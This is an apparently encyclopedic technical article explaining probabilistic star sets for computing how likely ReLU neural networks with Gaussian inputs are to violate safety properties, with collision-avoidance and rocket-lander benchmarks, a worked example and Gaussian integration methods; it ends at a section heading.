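# Probabilistic star sets: computing the violation probability of neural networks with Gaussian inputs

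## Verifying a network, and asking how often it fails

A probabilistic star set, or ProbStar, is used to compute how likely a neural network is to produce a forbidden output when its inputs are random. It consists of a polytope (a region with flat faces) and a Gaussian distribution over the variables that describe the polytope's points. Hoang-Dung Tran and co-workers introduced ProbStars in 2023. The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system meets a stated requirement on every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried.

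Interest in verifying neural networks grew as engineers began to consider them for tasks where a wrong output can kill people, such as keeping aircraft apart. Most verification tools return a verdict of safe or unsafe. A ProbStar tool also returns the probability of a violation. The information this adds depends on what the verdict means.

### The yes/no question

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Start from the input vector, v₀ = x. Hidden layer k multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a bias vector bₖ, and applies an activation function to each entry. In the networks that matter here the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so that

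vₖ = ReLU(Wₖ vₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

and the output layer applies only the weights and the bias. A neuron is active when its argument is positive and passes through unchanged; otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. Once it is settled which neurons are active, every layer is an affine map (a matrix product plus a constant), and so is the whole network f. A ReLU network is therefore a patchwork of affine functions, each valid on its own polytope of inputs. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, though many may never occur.

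The bends can cancel. The running example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each hidden neuron bends at zero, but the output always equals the input.

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety property as an input region I and an unsafe output region U. The property is linear when linear inequalities describe the unsafe region, U = {y : Hy ≤ g}. The network f is safe if no x in I has f(x) in U. A single violating input makes it unsafe, so verification means either finding one or proving that none exists. Katz and colleagues do this with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that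 is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

Some tools save time by computing a larger, simpler region that is certain to contain all the network's outputs. If that region does not overlap U, the network is safe. If it does, the overlap may consist of points the network cannot output, so the tool has to return "unknown" unless it finds a real counterexample another way.

### From whether to how often

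Now let the input be a random vector X with a known distribution. The violation probability is

p = P(f(X) ∈ U).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, ask instead for the probability that the output satisfies the property, which is 1 − p.

A network can be unsafe whether the probability of a violation is zero or close to one. For example, the output of the network above equals its input x. If x ranges over the interval from −1 to 1 and every output of at least 1 is unsafe, then only x = 1 violates the property. That one point makes the network unsafe, but the probability of drawing it is zero under any distribution with a density. If the threshold is lowered to −0.9, the network is still unsafe, and 95% of inputs violate the property under a uniform distribution.

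So a positive violation probability proves that a network is unsafe, but a probability of zero does not prove it safe. Whether to ask how often a network fails or whether it can fail at all depends on where the inputs come from. Sensor noise can reasonably be modelled as random, and an engineer who must keep failures below a set limit needs to know the rate. An adversary chooses the input rather than drawing it from a distribution, so the right question is still whether any violating input exists.

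Most of the work on ProbStars and their rivals takes X to be Gaussian. A Gaussian N(μ, Σ) in d dimensions has a mean vector μ, a covariance matrix Σ and the density

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / √((2π)ᵈ det Σ).

Gaussian inputs are convenient because affine maps preserve them. If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then AX + b is also Gaussian, with mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ. Applying a ReLU breaks this property because it sets every negative value to exactly zero.

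A Gaussian also has no bounds, while methods that propagate sets need a bounded input. The usual remedy is truncation. One keeps the part of the distribution inside a box B, throws away the rest, and divides the density by P(X ∈ B) so that it again integrates to 1. When the coordinates are independent, with means μᵢ, standard deviations σᵢ and box sides from lᵢ to uᵢ, the probability of the box is a product of one-dimensional terms,

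P(X ∈ B) = ∏ᵢ ½ [erf((uᵢ − μᵢ)/(σᵢ√2)) − erf((lᵢ − μᵢ)/(σᵢ√2))],

where erf is the error function, which any numerical library supplies. This number is the input mass. If every side of the box lies three standard deviations from the mean, each factor is 0.9973, and five inputs give 0.9973⁵ ≈ 0.9866. That is the input mass which Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, list for their five-input test cases, so their boxes evidently reach three standard deviations each way. StarV is the Python tool in which the ProbStar methods are implemented.

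StarV does not divide the violation probability by the probability mass of the input box. When every input in the box violates the property, it gives a violation probability of 0.9866 rather than 1. The remaining 1.3% is the probability of inputs outside the box, which the analysis does not cover.

### Sampling, and its trouble with rare events

There is an obvious way to estimate p. Draw N independent inputs, run the network on each, count the K outputs that land in U, and take K/N. This is Monte Carlo estimation. It works for any network and any distribution one can sample from, and its average over many repetitions is exactly p. Its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is

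√(p(1 − p)/N).

This formula does not include the number of inputs to the network, which is a strength. The weakness is the error relative to p, which is about 1/√(Np) for small p.

Suppose p is one in a million and N is ten million. The expected number of violations is 10, with a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2, so the estimate is typically off by about a third. Counts from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. Reducing the relative error to 1% requires 10,000 expected violations, or ten billion samples. In the StarV experiments, ten million samples on a small network took about 223 seconds; at that rate, ten billion would take 62 hours. Better code would shorten this time, but each halving of the error would still require four times as many samples. Finding no violations is also weak evidence that a network is safe, because a million samples from this unsafe network would contain none about 37%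 of the time.

Tran and colleagues add that sampling may run into memory problems when violations are rare. This is the weaker complaint, since a program can process samples in batches and keep only a running count. The European Space Agency's page *Mission Analysis* objects that a simulation campaign tests finitely many points and leaves the inputs between them unassessed. This objection is decisive against using sampling to answer the yes/no question, but it matters much less when sampling is used to estimate p, because the standard error already accounts for the points that were not sampled.

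The standard error is also useful for checking other methods. For one collision-avoidance network, StarV's exact algorithm gives a violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, so ten million samples should produce about 91 hits, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The sampled estimate reported beside it, 4 × 10⁻⁷, corresponds to 4 hits. This shortfall of nine standard deviations is too large to be chance, and dividing by the input mass would change the expected count by only about one hit. Either the two runs used different input distributions or one of the figures is wrong.

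### Star sets

To do better than sampling, a method has to handle whole regions of inputs at once, and for that it needs a way of writing regions down that survives the trip through a network. A star set is a set of the form

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

The vector c is the star set's centre, the columns of the matrix V are its basis vectors, and the entries of α are its predicate variables, which must satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. For example, a box is a star set whose centre is the box's midpoint, whose basis vectors lie along the axes and have the box's half-widths as their lengths, and whose inequalities keep every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

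This form is attractive because it makes two operations easy. Applying an affine map x ↦ Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and the basis to WV, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Cutting the set with a half-space Hx ≤ g leaves the centre and basis unchanged and adds one row, (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, to the inequalities. Neither operation requires more computation than a matrix product. Verification uses both repeatedly, because a ReLU network only applies affine maps and treats the two sides of each hyperplane zᵢ = 0 differently.

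If x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1 and the output is y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, the output set is a star with centre 0.5, basis (1, −1) and the inequalities that define the input square. If outputs of at most 0 are unsafe, the cut adds the row α₁ − α₂ ≤ −0.5. This leaves a triangle in the α-plane with corners (−1, −0.5), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The predicate variables here are the inputs, so the triangle contains exactly the violating inputs. The star preserves this link between outputs and inputs even though the output has only one dimension, and ProbStars depend on it. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set with a multivariate normal distribution on α.

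A polyhedron can also be stored as a list of inequalities on x itself. Cutting it is as easy as cutting a star, but mapping it through a matrix that has no inverse means eliminating variables or converting to a list of corners, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. In their paper on *NNV*, a Matlab verification tool, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) blame this conversion for the poor scaling of their own polyhedron method, which timed out on most of the collision-avoidance networks. Stars have drawbacks too, since finding the range of a coordinate or checking that a star is not empty requires solving a linear program, and the number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

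Before stars were applied to neural networks, Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) used them to verify linear dynamical systems by simulation, and Bak and Duggirala (2017) developed them further. Because the system is linear, it is enough to simulate the centre and each basis vector once. Every other trajectory from the set combines those runs using the same coefficients α that give its starting point. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau et al., 2019) extended stars to ReLU networks. Its exact algorithm, using several processor cores, ran about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average. It could also construct the complete set of counterexamples, whereas Reluplex stops at one. The paper also gave an over-approximate version. In the NNV experiments, this version proved 29 of 45 networks safe on one property, compared with 2 for the cruder zonotopes (roughly,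 stars whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1).

### Two benchmarks

Nearly every ProbStar result concerns one of two families of small networks. The better-known family comes from ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the decision logic in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

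Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories clear-of-conflict, weak right, strong right, weak left and strong left. The network's advisory is the one with the lowest score. Network x-y is for the x-th possible previous advisory (x = 1 means clear-of-conflict) and the y-th of nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

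Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The ProbStar experiments use three of them.

| Property | Input region | Requirement | Networks in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2: distant, much slower intruder | ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 | Clear-of-conflict does not have the highest score | All with x ≥ 2 |
| P3: intruder straight ahead, approaching | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 | Clear-of-conflict does not have the lowest score | All but 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9 |
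| P4: intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | Clear-of-conflict does not have the lowest score | All but 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9 |

The limits of the networks' input ranges close off the open-ended inequalities, so each region is a box. The unsafe outputs form a polytope with four inequalities: y₁ ≥ yᵢ for P2, and y₁ ≤ yᵢ for P3 and P4, with i from 2 to 5. (Li and colleagues describe P2 with the inequality reversed. This is probably a slip, since a slow intruder ten miles away is just where clear-of-conflict ought to score best.)

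P2 shows why a violation probability is useful. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, and they later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. The "unsafe" verdicts give little indication of which networks violate P2 often and which rarely do.

P3 and P4 held on all 42 networks in the original test. When NNV ran them on all 45, each failed on three. These must be the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out, since both properties held on the rest. Those three cover situations with a minute or more until vertical separation is lost, where clear-of-conflict may well be the right advice. The StarV paper's published examples are P2 on network 1-6, P3 on 1-7 and P4 on 1-9, all outside the original scope. They are fair tests of an algorithm, but their violation probabilities are not evidence that the networks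 would be dangerous in flight.

Later authors added the Gaussian too, since the properties specify only regions. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses a uniform distribution over the same input region for P2, which defines a different violation probability for the same network and property.

The other benchmark, the rocket lander, comes from Yang and colleagues, who adapted a well-known lunar-landing simulation to model the first stage of a Falcon 9 landing on a barge. They trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. Each controller has nine inputs: the horizontal and vertical positions and velocities, the tilt angle θ, the angular velocity ω, and the three previous control actions. It has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and three outputs, which set the main engine's power, its nozzle angle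 φ, and the side thrusters' power F_S.

The lander has two symmetric safety properties. The right-tilt property applies when θ is between −20° and −6°, ω < 0, and the previous nozzle angle and side thrust are both at most 0. The controller must then choose φ < 0 or F_S < 0. The left-tilt property applies when θ is between 6° and 20°, and ω and the same two previous actions are all at least 0. It requires φ > 0 or F_S > 0. Neither property limits position or velocity, so Yang and colleagues took those bounds from the states that the original controller had explored in training. The controllers end in a tanh function, which is not piecewise linear. Since tanh preserves sign and both properties concern only signs, the researchers could drop it and verify the ReLU part alone.

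## What a ProbStar is and how it passes through a ReLU network

A Gaussian stops being Gaussian at the first ReLU, so we can't compute the violation probability by propagating only a mean and a covariance through the network. A ProbStar instead keeps the Gaussian at the input, as the distribution of its predicate variables α. Layers leave this distribution unchanged and update only the formula that maps α to neuron values and the inequalities that specify where the formula holds.

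Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars*, introduced the construction. Tran later wrote it as a tuple of four parts, ⟨c, V, P, N⟩. The first two are the centre and the basis matrix of an ordinary star set, P is the predicate (the list of inequalities Cα ≤ d), and N is a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ) for the predicate variables. The probability of the ProbStar is

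P(Cα ≤ d), where α ~ N(μ, Σ).

Neither c nor V appears in this formula, so two ProbStars with the same inequalities and the same Gaussian have the same probability, even if one is a five-dimensional region and the other is a single point.

For a box of inputs, the simplest choice is c = 0 and V equal to the identity matrix, so that α is the input itself. Alternatively, c can be the box's midpoint and V can contain its half-widths. Each αᵢ then ranges from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of ⅓ if the box reaches three standard deviations each way. Both versions describe the same random input. In general, the input c + Vα has mean c + Vμ and covariance VΣVᵀ, so this form can also represent correlated inputs. An input that never varies needs no predicate variable. For example, property P4 of the collision-avoidance networks fixes the intruder's heading at zero, which leaves four random inputs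 out of five. StarV therefore lists its input mass as 0.9973⁴ ≈ 0.9892.

In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues describe a ProbStar as an affine map of a truncated Gaussian. Its probability, however, is the mass of the original Gaussian inside the truncation region, before any rescaling to make the total 1. The method adds up these probabilities.

### What each layer does to it

Affine layers and half-space cuts work as they do for any star set. An affine layer changes only c and V, so the probability stays the same. A cut adds an inequality, so the probability falls or stays the same.

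The ReLU takes more work. Write Vᵢ for the i-th row of V. The argument of neuron i is then

zᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα,

an affine function of α. If zᵢ is never negative on the star, the ReLU changes nothing. If zᵢ is never positive, the neuron always outputs 0, so cᵢ and every entry of Vᵢ become 0. The remaining case is an undecided neuron, whose argument takes both signs on the star. Here the algorithm splits the star in two:

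- The active half gets the extra inequality −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ, which is zᵢ ≥ 0 rewritten in terms of α. Its centre and basis do not change.
- The inactive half gets Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ, which is zᵢ ≤ 0. Its i-th coordinate becomes zero, so cᵢ and the row Vᵢ are replaced by zeros.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call this operation stepReLU in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. It is exact because the ReLU is an affine map on each half. *Star Set Reachability*, a page in VeriVITAL's documentation for the NNV tool, describes the inactive half as having a generator *column* set to zero. This must be a mistake, because a column of V holds the effect of one predicate variable on every neuron in the layer, and zeroing it would alter neurons that the split does not involve.

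Setting rows to zero flattens the star. After a few inactive neurons, V may map many values of α to the same point, and VΣVᵀ then has no inverse, so the layer's values have no density in their own space. A method that stored the output distribution would have to handle these collapsed pieces. A ProbStar keeps its inequalities in α-space, where the Gaussian still has its original density.

### Why the probabilities add

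Every branch uses the same predicate variables as the input set, so it represents both a piece of the output set and the piece of input space that produces it.

A split on neuron i divides the star into two halves, one where zᵢ ≥ 0 and one where zᵢ ≤ 0, which overlap only where zᵢ = 0. Since the neuron was undecided, zᵢ is not constant on the star, so the row Vᵢ has a nonzero entry and the overlap lies in the hyperplane Vᵢα = −cᵢ. A hyperplane has probability zero under a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix, so the probabilities of the halves add up to the probability of the star they came from. The same holds at every later split, so the probabilities of the final branches add up to the input mass.

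Suppose branch k ends with centre c⁽ᵏ⁾, basis V⁽ᵏ⁾ and inequalities C⁽ᵏ⁾α ≤ d⁽ᵏ⁾, and the unsafe outputs are those with Hy ≤ g. The violation probability over the input box is

p = Σₖ P(C⁽ᵏ⁾α ≤ d⁽ᵏ⁾ and HV⁽ᵏ⁾α ≤ g − Hc⁽ᵏ⁾).

No term corrects for double counting, because there is none to correct.

The pieces have to be compared by their inputs, because their output sets can overlap. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. On inputs from −1 to 1 it has two branches, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and both have the interval from 0 to 1 as their output set. The two probabilities must still be added, because each input belongs to one branch or the other.

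StarV's results allow a partial check that the branches cover the input set without gaps or overlaps. For property P3 on network 1-7, the exact algorithm produced 500 branches, all unsafe, with a total probability of 0.986574. The product formula for the input box gives the same six digits; gaps or overlaps would have changed the total. This does not test the intersection with the unsafe region, because intersecting the branches with it removed nothing.

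The shared variables also let an engineer find the inputs that cause a violation without inverting the network. Tran and colleagues prove that the full set of these inputs is a union of stars, one for each unsafe branch, each combining the original centre and basis with that branch's final inequalities.

### The exact algorithm

Exact reachability applies these operations until no layer is left. For a network whose hidden layers all use ReLUs, it runs as follows.

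1. Take a star from the current list and apply the layer's weights and bias.
2. Find the range of each neuron's argument. Its lower end is cᵢ plus the minimum of Vᵢα over all α with Cα ≤ d, and its upper end is cᵢ plus the maximum. Each is a linear program.
3. Go through the neurons one by one. Leave the coordinate alone if the lower end is at least 0, set it to zero if the upper end is at most 0, and split otherwise. Later neurons in the layer then act on both halves.
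4. Check each half for emptiness with another linear program, and drop it if no α satisfies its inequalities.
5. Pass the surviving stars to the next layer. At the output layer, apply the weights and bias, add the rows for the unsafe region, drop whatever has become empty, and sum the probabilities of the rest.

Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, state that a star is empty exactly when its inequalities have no solution. Checking for emptiness therefore involves only the predicate variables, however wide the layer is. For a collision-avoidance network, the check has five variables and at most 314 inequalities: 10 for the input box, one for each of the 300 neurons, and 4 for the unsafe region.

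The 2019 version of the algorithm computes the ranges from the star as it enters the ReLU step, before any neuron has split it, so they can be out of date after the first split. Take the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1. Both hidden neurons have inputs that range from −1 to 1, so both count as undecided. Once the first split has imposed x ≥ 0, the second neuron's input can no longer be positive, but the stored range still triggers a split. The active half of that split requires x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which leaves only the point x = 0. Strict inequalities would make this half empty, but linear programs use non-strict ones, so an implementation may keep the point as a separate branch. This branch takes some time to process and adds nothing to the probability.

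"Exact" refers only to the sets. StarV integrates the Gaussian over each unsafe polytope numerically, so the probability it computes has some error.

The algorithm does not need a bounded input region. Antal and colleagues point out that exact splitting works the same way on unbounded sets, although their own program does not support them. A ProbStar could then start with no inequalities and cover the whole Gaussian, though this would presumably leave more neurons undecided. StarV instead keeps the box and reports a range for the violation probability. For P2 on network 1-6, the violation probability inside the box is 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and the probability mass outside it is 0.0134. If every input outside the box were a violation, the total would also be about 0.0134, roughly 1,500 times the computed figure. This hardly matters for P2, which applies only to inputs inside the box, but it would matter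 for a requirement meant to hold everywhere.

### How many branches there are

If every neuron split every star, a network with 300 neurons would end up with 2³⁰⁰ branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tran and colleagues remark that the real number is usually much smaller, and the StarV results bear them out:

| Property and network | Output branches | Unsafe branches | Time, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 on 1-6 | 376,352 | 80,621 | 1,287 s |
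| P3 on 1-7 | 500 | 500 | 7.5 s |
| P4 on 1-9 | 471 | 471 | 7.2 s |

Part of the explanation is geometric. The first layer's 50 neurons cut the input space along 50 hyperplanes. In five dimensions, 50 hyperplanes make at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 ≈ 2.4 million

pieces, where the terms count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of them. The 2⁵⁰ patterns one could write down for the layer number about 10¹⁵, so nearly all of them never occur. Later layers cut each piece further, but the dimension stays at five. The low number of inputs is doing a lot of the work here, and nothing similar protects a network that takes an image with thousands of varying pixels.

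The size of the input region also affects running time. P3 and P4 confine the aircraft to a small set of situations, so most neurons never change sign there, while P2 covers nearly the full range of angles. Antal and colleagues saw the same contrast with a separate implementation that computes sets without probabilities. Their exact analysis, also on 16 cores, averaged 279 seconds for P3 and about 12 hours for P2, with three networks failing to finish within 48 hours. The exact method also failed in 4 of 16 cases on their drone controllers, which have only two or three hidden layers.

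VeriVITAL suggests dividing the input set into smaller parts, each with fewer undecided neurons. This works because the probabilities of the parts add up, just as those of the branches do. Splitting helps with memory and with spreading the work over processors, but it does not reduce the total number of branches, because an activation pattern that occurs in two parts creates a branch in each.

The probability is spread very unevenly over the branches. In the P2 example, the 80,621 unsafe branches have a total probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁰ each on average. StarV's approximate algorithm therefore discards improbable branches as it runs.

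### Which activation functions allow this

Exact splitting works only for activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces. On each piece, the neuron's output is an affine function of α, and the boundary between two pieces is a hyperplane. StarV's ProbStar methods support four such functions.

| Function | Value at z | Pieces | What happens to coordinate i |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 2 | set to 0, or unchanged |
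| LeakyReLU | max(γz, z), with 0 < γ < 1 | 2 | multiplied by γ, or unchanged |
| Satlin | z, limited to the range 0 to 1 | 3 | set to 0, unchanged, or set to 1 |
| Satlins | z, limited to the range −1 to 1 | 3 | set to −1, unchanged, or set to 1 |

To set a coordinate to a constant, the algorithm puts zeros in the row Vᵢ and the constant in cᵢ. Antal and colleagues work out the three-way split for a "hard tanh" with adjustable limits, of which Satlin and Satlins are special cases. With either function, n undecided neurons can produce up to 3ⁿ branches. A LeakyReLU produces as many branches as a ReLU but never flattens them, because multiplying a row by γ does not set it to zero. Antal and colleagues also give an exact split for the unit step, which jumps from one constant to another. The argument for adding probabilities would also apply to the unit step, but it is not among the functions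 StarV lists as supported for ProbStars.

Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so no finite number of splits makes them affine. Once the next layer adds several of their outputs together, the inputs that satisfy a linear condition no longer form a polytope, and there is no system Cα ≤ d to integrate over. A curved function at the end of the network can be harmless, as the final tanh was in the rocket lander network, because the lander's properties depend only on the signs of the outputs, which tanh preserves.

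### A network with two neurons

All of this fits into an example small enough to do by hand. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and two outputs. Both layers have zero bias and the weight matrix

W = [[1, −1], [1, 1]],

written row by row. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0. The first, x₁, has standard deviation ⅔ and ranges from −2 to 2, and the second, x₂, has standard deviation ⅓ and ranges from −1 to 1. Both ranges end at three standard deviations, so the input mass is 0.9973² ≈ 0.9946. An output is a violation if y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2.

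The input ProbStar has c = (0, 0), V equal to the identity, μ = (0, 0) and Σ with 4/9 and 1/9 on the diagonal. Its inequalities are −2 ≤ α₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, so α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. After the first layer's weights, V = W, and the arguments of the neurons are

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Both z₁ and z₂ range from −3 to 3, so each neuron could be active or inactive. Splitting on z₁ cuts the box along the line x₁ = x₂, and splitting on z₂ cuts both halves along x₁ = −x₂. Each of the four branches then passes through the output layer. If both neurons are active, for example, the basis becomes W times W, which is [[0, −2], [2, 0]], and the output is (−2x₂, 2x₁). If only the second is active, the first row of V is zero before the output layer, so V is [[0, 0], [1, 1]] and multiplying it by W gives [[−1, −1], [1, 1]].

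| Active neurons | Inputs in the branch | Output (y₁, y₂) | Probability without the box | Probability within the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | (−2x₂, 2x₁) | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\| | (0, 0) | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| Second only | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | (−x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| First only | x₂ ≤ −\|x₁\| | (x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 0.148 | 0.146 |

The probabilities without the box can be computed from angles. Dividing each input by its standard deviation gives a pair of standard Gaussians, whose joint density is the same in every direction, so the probability of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its share of the full circle. After the division, the lines x₂ = ±x₁ have slopes of ±2. The wedge where both neurons are active then spans 2 arctan 2 ≈ 126.9°, so its probability is 126.9/360 ≈ 0.352. The wedge where only the second is active spans 53.1°, which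 gives 0.148. The box removes a small part of every wedge, and the four probabilities within it add up to the input mass of 0.9946, apart from rounding.

In the output plane, the branch with both neurons active is a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 4), (−2, 4) and (−2, 2). The branches with one active neuron are two of its edges, and the branch with none is the corner (0, 0). A tool that only checks whether an unsafe output is reachable could discard the last three branches, since the pentagon contains all their points. A ProbStar tool has to keep them because it adds up the probability from every branch. If the unsafe outputs were those with y₂ ≤ 0, the pentagon would touch the unsafe region only at (0, 0) and add nothing to the violation probability, while the branch with no active neuron would add 0.351.

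An output is unsafe when y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2. When both neurons are active, these conditions become x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≥ 1, so the unsafe inputs in the box form a rectangle with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. When neither neuron is active, the output is (0, 0), which is safe. When only the first is active, y₁ is never negative, so that branch is also safe. When only the second is active, y₂ ≥ 2 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, which holds in that branch only at (1, 1), a corner of the rectangle. A solver that uses non-strict inequalities would therefore count two unsafe branches, the second with probability zero.

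The sides of the rectangle are parallel to the axes and the inputs are independent, so the probability is a product. Both sides run from 1.5 to 3 standard deviations above the mean. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

p = (Φ(3) − Φ(1.5))² ≈ 0.0655² ≈ 0.0043.

A million random inputs should therefore produce about 4,285 violations, give or take 65. Most polytopes from real networks have slanted faces, so no product formula applies to them.

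If we lower the first threshold from −1 to −2, a violation requires y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2. The condition on x₂ becomes x₂ ≥ 1, but the box stops at x₂ = 1, so the rectangle shrinks to the line segment from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Inputs on this segment still cause violations: (1.5, 1), for example, gives hidden values of 0.5 and 2.5 and the output (−2, 3). The network is therefore unsafe, but its violation probability is zero because the segment has no area.

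Here the verdict is much more sensitive to small changes than the probability is. With a threshold of −1.99, the segment widens into a strip with probability about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, and with −2.01, the box contains no violating input. A rounding error in a weight, or the tolerance of a linear-programming solver, could also change the verdict from unsafe to safe, while the computed probability would barely change.

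## Computing the Gaussian probability of a star

In a real network, splitting can leave thousands of polytopes with slanted faces, and StarV has to integrate a Gaussian over each one. No general formula exists for this integral, so the accuracy of the violation probability depends on how well a program estimates it.

### Why there is no formula

Any Gaussian can be reduced to a standard one. Factor the covariance as Σ = RRᵀ and write α = μ + Rz, where the entries of z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

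P(Cα ≤ d) = P(Az ≤ b), with A = CR and b = d − Cμ.

The density of z is the same in every direction, so all the difficulty lies in the shape of the polytope. A single half-space aᵀz ≤ b has probability Φ(b/‖a‖). A box has a product of such terms, because the limits on each variable do not depend on the others. With a slanted face they do. In two dimensions the probability becomes

∫ φ(z₁) [Φ(u(z₁)) − Φ(l(z₁))] dz₁,

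where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and l(z₁) and u(z₁) are the limits on z₂ for a given z₁. This integral rarely reduces to standard functions, and each further variable adds another layer of integration. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, uses one of the few exceptions as a test case: if n Gaussians have mean 0, equal variances and a correlation of ½ between every pair, they are all positive with probability 1/(n + 1).

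Li and colleagues avoid the integral by using only boxes aligned with the Gaussian's own axes, for which the product formula holds. But it takes many such boxes to fill a region with slanted faces.

Brute force is also impractical. A five-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis has ten billion points for each branch. For property P2 and network 1-6, the average unsafe branch has a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so plain sampling would require roughly nine billion samples to get one expected hit in such a branch.

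### Genz's transformation

In 1992 Alan Genz published a sampling method in which every draw falls inside the region. It became the default in Fortran, Matlab and R. The region has the form l ≤ Az ≤ u, where A has as many rows as there are variables and any of the limits may be infinite.

1. Rotate the variables so that A becomes a lower triangular matrix L. A rotated standard Gaussian is still a standard Gaussian, so the probability stays the same. The first row now involves only x₁, the second only x₁ and x₂, and so on.
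2. Read the limits on x₁ from the first row: l₁/L₁₁ and u₁/L₁₁. Compute the probability q₁ that a standard Gaussian falls between them, and draw x₁ from that part of the Gaussian.
3. Substitute x₁ into the second row, which gives limits on x₂. Compute q₂, draw x₂, and carry on in the same way to the last row. The final variable needs no draw, because only its probability qₙ matters.
4. Multiply the probabilities. The product q₁q₂…qₙ is one estimate.
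5. Repeat with new draws and average the products.

The program draws a value between limits l′ and u′ by taking a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and computing Φ⁻¹(Φ(l′) + U(Φ(u′) − Φ(l′))). The average of the products is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true probability.

For example, take the region x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ x₁. By symmetry, its probability is half that of both variables exceeding 2, or ½ × 0.02275² ≈ 2.59 × 10⁻⁴. Each draw in Genz's method gives the product of a constant factor, 0.02275, and 1 − Φ(x₁), which varies with the draw. The standard deviation of this product is 58% of its mean, so the average of 10,000 products has a relative error of about 0.6%. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws would yield 2.6 hits on average, with a relative error of 62%, and would need more than 11,000 times as many draws to match Genz's accuracy.

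Quasi-Monte Carlo improves on this by replacing the random numbers U with a sequence that covers the unit cube evenly. With N points, the error shrinks roughly like 1/N, apart from powers of ln N, instead of 1/√N. A fixed sequence gives no standard error, so Botev uses a method by Genz and Frank Bretz that restores some randomness. It builds the points from multiples of the square roots of primes, divides them into 12 batches, and shifts each batch by a different random amount. The answer is the mean of the 12 batch estimates, and their spread gives the error.

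The order of the constraints affects the spread of the estimates but not their expected value. Finding the best order is intractable, so Genz and Bretz use a rule of thumb. A more serious weakness is that the error estimate comes from the same samples as the probability estimate. If a small part of the region contributes most of the probability and no sample lands there, all 12 batches can give similar values that are far too low.

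### Botev's minimax tilting

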